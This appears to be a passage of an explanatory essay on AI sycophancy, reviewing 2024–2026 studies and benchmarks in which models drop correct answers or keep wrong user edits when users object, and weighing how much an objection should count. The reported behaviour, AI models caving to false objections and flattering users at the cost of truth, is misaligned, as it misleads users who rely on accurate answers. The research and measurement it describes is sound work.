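An AI assistant can respond to an override immediately by changing its answer. This helps if the user has found a mistake, but many language models also abandon correct answers when someone objects, which researchers call sycophancy. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), Laban and colleagues found in 2024 that models reversed about 46% of their answers after a simple "are you sure?"

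More recent models vary widely. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them on 200 engineering problems about the forces in a truss, a framework of straight bars. The researchers first recorded which problems each model could solve. In a separate test, they showed it a correct solution from a simulated student who insisted that the work was wrong because friends, a professor and the textbook's answer key all disagreed. On problems the models had solved, the share of correct solutions they rejected ranged from 1.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 50% (GLM-5.3-Flash).

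A model that could solve the problems did not always stand by a correct solution when the student objected. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems but confirmed only 78% of the correct solutions after an objection, while GPT-6 Astra solved 97% and confirmed 96.5%.

The test had no version where the student asked neutrally whether the correct work was right, so some models may have rejected it anyway. The student's message also offered apparent evidence by citing a professor and an answer key, which are usually reliable. A person who couldn't do the calculation would be right to take them seriously, but these models could do it, which makes the rejections harder to justify.

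Researchers can measure whether a model changes its mind too much by comparing its changes in confidence with those warranted by Bayes' rule. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, then gave them advice supposedly from another AI system with a stated accuracy. In the main tests, on Google's Gemma 3 12B, when the model's first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule warranted. Supporting advice had almost the right effect, at 1.095 times.

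Suppose a model is 75% confident in its answer and an advisor with 70% accuracy disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to 56%, so it should keep its answer. If the fall were 2.58 times as large, its confidence would drop to 27% and it would switch. When Gemma's initial confidence was below about 77%, it usually switched even if the opposing advice was only 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin toss.

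The model also had the opposite bias, toward keeping its first answer. After opposing advice, it changed its answer 39% of the time when that answer was visible and 85% of the time when it was hidden. Seeing the answer raised the model's confidence without adding any evidence. In an ordinary conversation the model can see what it said before, so the two biases partly cancel out. These models are much older than the best ones now available, but the experiment shows why counting changed answers is not enough, since a model can keep the right answer just because it is biased toward its first one.

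Training may partly explain why AI models yield to users' objections. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of small open models at different stages of training. Before being trained as assistants, the models mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. Every version tested after that training gave up its answers more often. When the objection named another answer, most of these later versions abandoned firmly held answers almost as often as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, because a model weighing evidence should give up firmly held answers less often.

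### How much an objection should count

Ignoring objections would also be a mistake. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash successfully revised 90.9% of responses containing planted errors with brief feedback from a simulated user, and 81.7% without it.

But an objection alone may be weak evidence. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) found that when an assistant disagreed with real users, they pushed back 23.8% of the time if another model judged the assistant wrong, and 19.3% of the time if it judged the assistant right. They pushed back far less often when the assistant agreed with them (12.2% when it was judged wrong and 7.2% when right), so they were reacting mostly to being contradicted. At these rates, if an assistant disagrees with a user and is 80% sure of its answer, pushback should lower its confidence only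 to about 76%. An objection with a reason or a source could justify a much larger change.

A test of whether models respond well to correction therefore needs both good and bad corrections, just as a test of drivers needs both right and wrong advice. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 both kinds of hint on 500 items. With ordinary self-correction methods, the model accepted every valid hint but also about 8–11% of wrong ones. With a stricter check of the reasoning, it accepted no wrong hints but only 88% of valid ones. When it rejected a valid hint, it worked out the answer again, which mostly added computing time rather than reducing accuracy. The stricter check was therefore better in this test, but it could do more harm where the model can't find the answer on its own.

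Users can also contradict an agent by changing its work. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user make a plausible but wrong edit while a coding agent was fixing a bug. Across nine models, the share of tasks solved fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points. The two strongest models lost less than two points on the main tests, but eight and ten points on a small set of longer tasks. Of the failures that Tan and colleagues examined on tasks the agents had previously solved, 63.3% still contained the user's edit.

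In a control test with seven of the models, small edits that didn't conflict with the task lowered the average by only 0.1 points, so the interruption itself was not the problem. However, every conflicting edit was wrong by design, so an agent that removed any edit it disagreed with might score well and still be infuriating to work with.

### Decisions and facts

An advisor can accept a person's decision without accepting her reason for it. When a driver reports a closure, Waze reroutes her but waits for more reports before changing the map. Similarly, an AI assistant should shorten a report when asked, but should not agree that a correct figure in it is wrong.

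The simulated user in *SWE-Touch* asked the agent to fix the fault and, in effect, to keep an edit that prevented the fix. An agent that silently keeps the edit fails the task, and one that silently removes it may override a decision the user cares about. The agent could instead run the tests, explain the conflict and ask whether the user wants the fix or the edit. Acknowledging a user's concern is also different from endorsing an unsupported claim, and *FIGS* (2026) criticises earlier tests of sycophancy for not distinguishing the two.

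Developers' guidance allows for this distinction. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. The company's October 2026 update, "An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI", makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation and treats instructions as usually the clearest evidence of what people value. It lists honesty as a separate value. A model should therefore give great weight to a user's correction about what she wants, but faithfulness to her intent does not require it to affirm something false. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, which is useful when a correction could be either a decision or a factual claim.

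### What carries over from driving

The case for planning around likely overrides is stronger outside transport. Alibaba tested the approach in a randomized experiment with real packers, whereas the evidence for routes comes mostly from calculations and simulations. Other work also provides direct evidence that overrides have several causes and that people can approve bad advice without noticing.

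Methods for inferring preferences from routes apply to coding agents only by analogy. They need a set of options the person could have chosen and a measure of how the options differ, such as minutes and turns. A road map supplies both, but nobody can list every program an agent might have written. When a programmer rewrites an agent's function, we can infer that she preferred her version, as we can with a driver who leaves the recommended route. But it is much harder to tell whether she cared about speed, readability or the name of a variable.

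It is also not yet clear whether users' trust in AI agents falls after an error and then recovers, as drivers' trust does. The Claude Code figures compare users with different amounts of experience, not the same user before and after a mistake. A company could test this by measuring whether users reject more of an agent's next ten actions after it breaks something, and how many successful tasks it takes for the rejection rate to return to normal. It would need to compare tasks of similar difficulty, because a hard task could cause both the mistake and the later rejections.

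Findings about system-optimal routes apply even more narrowly, because one programmer who accepts an agent's advice usually doesn't make the same advice worse for the next programmer. They apply better where people compete for something limited, as ride-hailing drivers do for passengers.
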